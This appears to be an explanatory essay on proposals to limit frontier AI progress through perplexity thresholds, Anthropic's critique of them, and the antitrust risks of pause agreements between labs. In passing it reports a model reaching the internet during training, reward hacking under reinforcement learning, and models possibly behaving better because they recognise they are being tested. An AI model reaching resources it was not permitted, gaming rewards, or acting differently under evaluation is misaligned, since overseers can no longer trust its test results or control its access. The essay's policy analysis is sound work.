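On 20 September, one of OpenAI's models connected to the internet during training, which it shouldn't have been able to do. In response, the company stopped training and testing its most capable models, then resumed training 11 days later, according to Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026). OpenAI said the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and it wants common rules so that careful companies don't fall behind.

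### Limiting how well a model predicts text

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by the company's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, proposes perplexity as a quantity for such rules to limit. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a text. Perplexity measures how well it does this, and a lower score is better.

Suppose a model predicts a text of three tokens, giving the correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse, 4, so the model did as well as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A model that gave each correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Developers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, which is 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

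On OpenAI's main test set, drawn from its own code, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" at 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. Developers would agree not to go below a certain score until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring their models, such as a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

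Altman and Greg Brockman backed the measure on 30 November. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and names a kind of milestone for lifting them. But it leaves out most of the terms of an agreement. As Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, it doesn't set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or say what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

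A limit on perplexity has one clear advantage over a compute threshold in that it doesn't become looser as training methods become more efficient.

But scores from different companies are hard to compare, partly because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total score of 100. If one company divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their scores per token are 1.0 and 0.8. Microsoft avoided this problem by using OpenAI's test set and method of dividing text, and reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests that companies measure per byte of text instead. This would remove the difference in tokens, but companies would still need a common test set.

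A company could also make its model look worse than it is. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. If a company made a model that scores 0.76 give one token in every 50 a probability of one in a million, its score would rise to about 1.02, which is worse than GPT-3.5's, but it would lose hardly any ability. An evaluator who inspected the training would probably notice a trick this crude, but one who saw only the score would not.

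### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own figures on 4 December and welcomed OpenAI's openness. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has a more basic objection, which is that perplexity misses everything a model learns from reinforcement learning after pretraining. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives the figures Kaplan used for OpenAI's models, with scores on a general index of capability:

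| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. thezvi notes that OpenAI's pretraining scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so a limit just below them would have allowed most of the progress of those years. The same limit would restrict more now, because the scores have improved quickly since GPT-5.3.

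Kaplan also warns that limiting pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can train a model to maximise its score rather than do what its developer intended. In Anthropic's automated tests, larger models had lower misalignment scores, with 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But more capable models are also better at recognising tests, so the larger ones may have behaved better only because they recognised that they were being tested. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its large models are safe.

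The two companies disagree less than this suggests. Pachocki admitted that the measure leaves out gains made after pretraining, and proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan would combine several checks, including capability tests, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, embedded auditors and a waiting period before a new model helps build the next one. Larsen and colleagues think a perplexity limit would be good, though weaker than other pacing proposals, and that it could be part of a larger set of rules.

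A limit on computation alone would work no better. Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, so an agreement that used California's threshold as its limit would not have restricted them.

### Why antitrust law distrusts such agreements

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If companies A and B both plan to release better models in March but agree to wait until September, their customers lose six months' use of those models. Builders lose in a similar way when cement makers agree to produce less.

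Some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, are illegal per se, which means courts condemn them without asking whether they did any good. Courts judge most others under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. A court that saw a pacing agreement as only a restriction on output would condemn it without weighing the two.

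Agreements to hold back innovation have a bad history. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using joint research as cover for delaying equipment that reduced air pollution. They settled without admitting it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean exhaust gases better than the law required. Unlike those agreements, a pacing agreement would delay a danger rather than a safety improvement, but outsiders can find it hard to tell which kind an agreement is.

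A safety argument may not help even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering endangered the public. The Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault" on the Sherman Act's basic policy, because Congress had already decided that competition was good. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks a court might look more favorably on a monitored pause triggered by dangerous test results, since AI's risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on outsiders. But unsafe engineering also kills outsiders, so the better distinction is that a narrow pause would target a measured danger, while the engineers banned price competition on every project.

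The legal risk depends on how the companies design the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work when its model fails a test, and other developers then stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend than a direct pact, but one company's failed test still holds back another's product. A formal pact is the riskiest, because the commitments, verification and penalties that make a pause more likely to hold are also the evidence a claimant needs to prove an agreement.

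Losing an antitrust suit over a slowdown could be expensive. If a court found that a six-month delay cost 10 million subscribers $5 a month each, the harm would be $300 million, and antitrust claimants can normally recover three times that, or $900 million. Six days after Amodei's essay, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company for allegedly agreeing to a slowdown that would restrict improvements to their products, according to Infobae. Public support for an essay is weak evidence of a pact, and both Anthropic and OpenAI released cheaper models four days later, but companies' lawyers will still notice how quickly the subscribers sued.

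### Sharing a warning or agreeing a date

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act covers joint research, joint production and some work on standards. It requires courts to judge these ventures under the rule of reason. If the members notify the government within 90 days of signing, anyone who successfully sues them over the venture can recover only the actual loss, plus interest and costs. In the example, that is $300 million instead of $900 million. A and B could therefore set up a joint laboratory to develop tests for bioweapon risk. But the Act generally excludes agreements that restrict members' other research, such as a promise to slow their own model development.

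The Justice Department and the FTC issued a joint statement in 2014 on sharing cybersecurity information. According to Mondaq, the agencies said that properly designed exchanges of technical information, such as signs of an attack and ways to block it, were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They did not give the same assurance about sharing prices, output or business plans. Details of a jailbreak, unlike a model's release date, are close to the threat information the statement covered.

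A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed plan. A favourable letter makes a federal case unlikely if the company described the plan fully. The letter doesn't make the plan legal or stop subscribers or state attorneys general from suing, although a judge may find the department's reasoning persuasive.

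| What A and B do | Likely antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| A tells B how to block a jailbreak | Low |
| They build a joint laboratory for safety tests | Low, if they don't restrict each other's own research |
| Each sets its own limit, and an evaluator reports publicly whether it kept to it | Fairly low, if neither promised the other anything |
| They agree on a common limit on capability | High |
| They agree not to release new models before September | Very high |

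New guidance could further reduce the antitrust risk of the safer activities, but an agency can't create an exemption that Congress hasn't passed. By June the Justice Department and the FTC had opened an inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors, and in September the department was considering guidance on AI safety.

### Who should be in the room

Developers who want a waiver have a reasonable case. A company that slows down alone loses customers. Agreeing with its rivals to slow down together would avoid that disadvantage, but it risks an antitrust lawsuit. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, reads Amodei's essay as a request for such a waiver, although the footnote offered government mediation as an alternative.

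Several current and former officials say companies don't need an antitrust exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, says the law doesn't prohibit legitimate safety work and that companies can make safe products without coordinating. Stanley Woodward, who oversees the division now, told frontier developers with concerns that "they would get a meeting". These officials are probably right about sharing jailbreaks and test methods, but that doesn't help two companies that want to agree on a limit. Mondaq also warns that private parties may still sue over cooperation that regulators accept.

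Others suspect the largest developers of protecting themselves from competition. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Il Foglio describes embedded evaluators as a way to raise rivals' costs, since Anthropic accepts them and then asks governments to impose them on everyone else. The American Conservative expects heavy rules to crush start-ups that can't afford to comply.

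The objection that an agreement would favour the leading companies is stronger against some parts of the plan than others. A team of evaluators might cost a small company as much as a large one, so requiring every company to have one would favour the large one. A limit on capability restrains the leaders first and gives the companies behind them time to catch up. It would protect the leaders only if the safeguards required to exceed it were so expensive that nobody else could afford them. A fair agreement would therefore apply only to companies near the limit, and the conditions for exceeding it would be public.

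Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial racing is dangerous but asks whether the industry should police itself when the man proposing the rules runs the leading company. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and explain how to structure safety talks without one.

Having government officials at the meetings would protect competitors from antitrust liability only if a statute authorized those officials to approve the agreement. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known of and acquiesced in their scheme to raise prices. The Supreme Court held that tacit approval did not give the companies immunity. Altman has suggested that discussing perplexity could help the White House Accord's signatories set standards, but the president's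 signature would not protect them if they agreed on a common limit at their meetings.

Congress could avoid the antitrust problem by ordering developers to stop at a specified threshold, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. Alternatively, Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defence, which includes protecting critical infrastructure, and gives members a defence against antitrust suits. The Attorney General must first find that an agreement less harmful to competition couldn't reasonably achieve the same purpose, and officials supervise the meetings. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate pandemic medical supplies.

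An agreement of this kind could set a common limit, have evaluators report compliance to the government rather than to rivals, and expire unless officials renewed it. Smaller developers could attend meetings and object. But the government has mostly used the section to increase supplies, so a court might doubt that it covers an agreement to slow AI development. The agreement would also need the support of a president who wants a slowdown, and Trump has rejected one.
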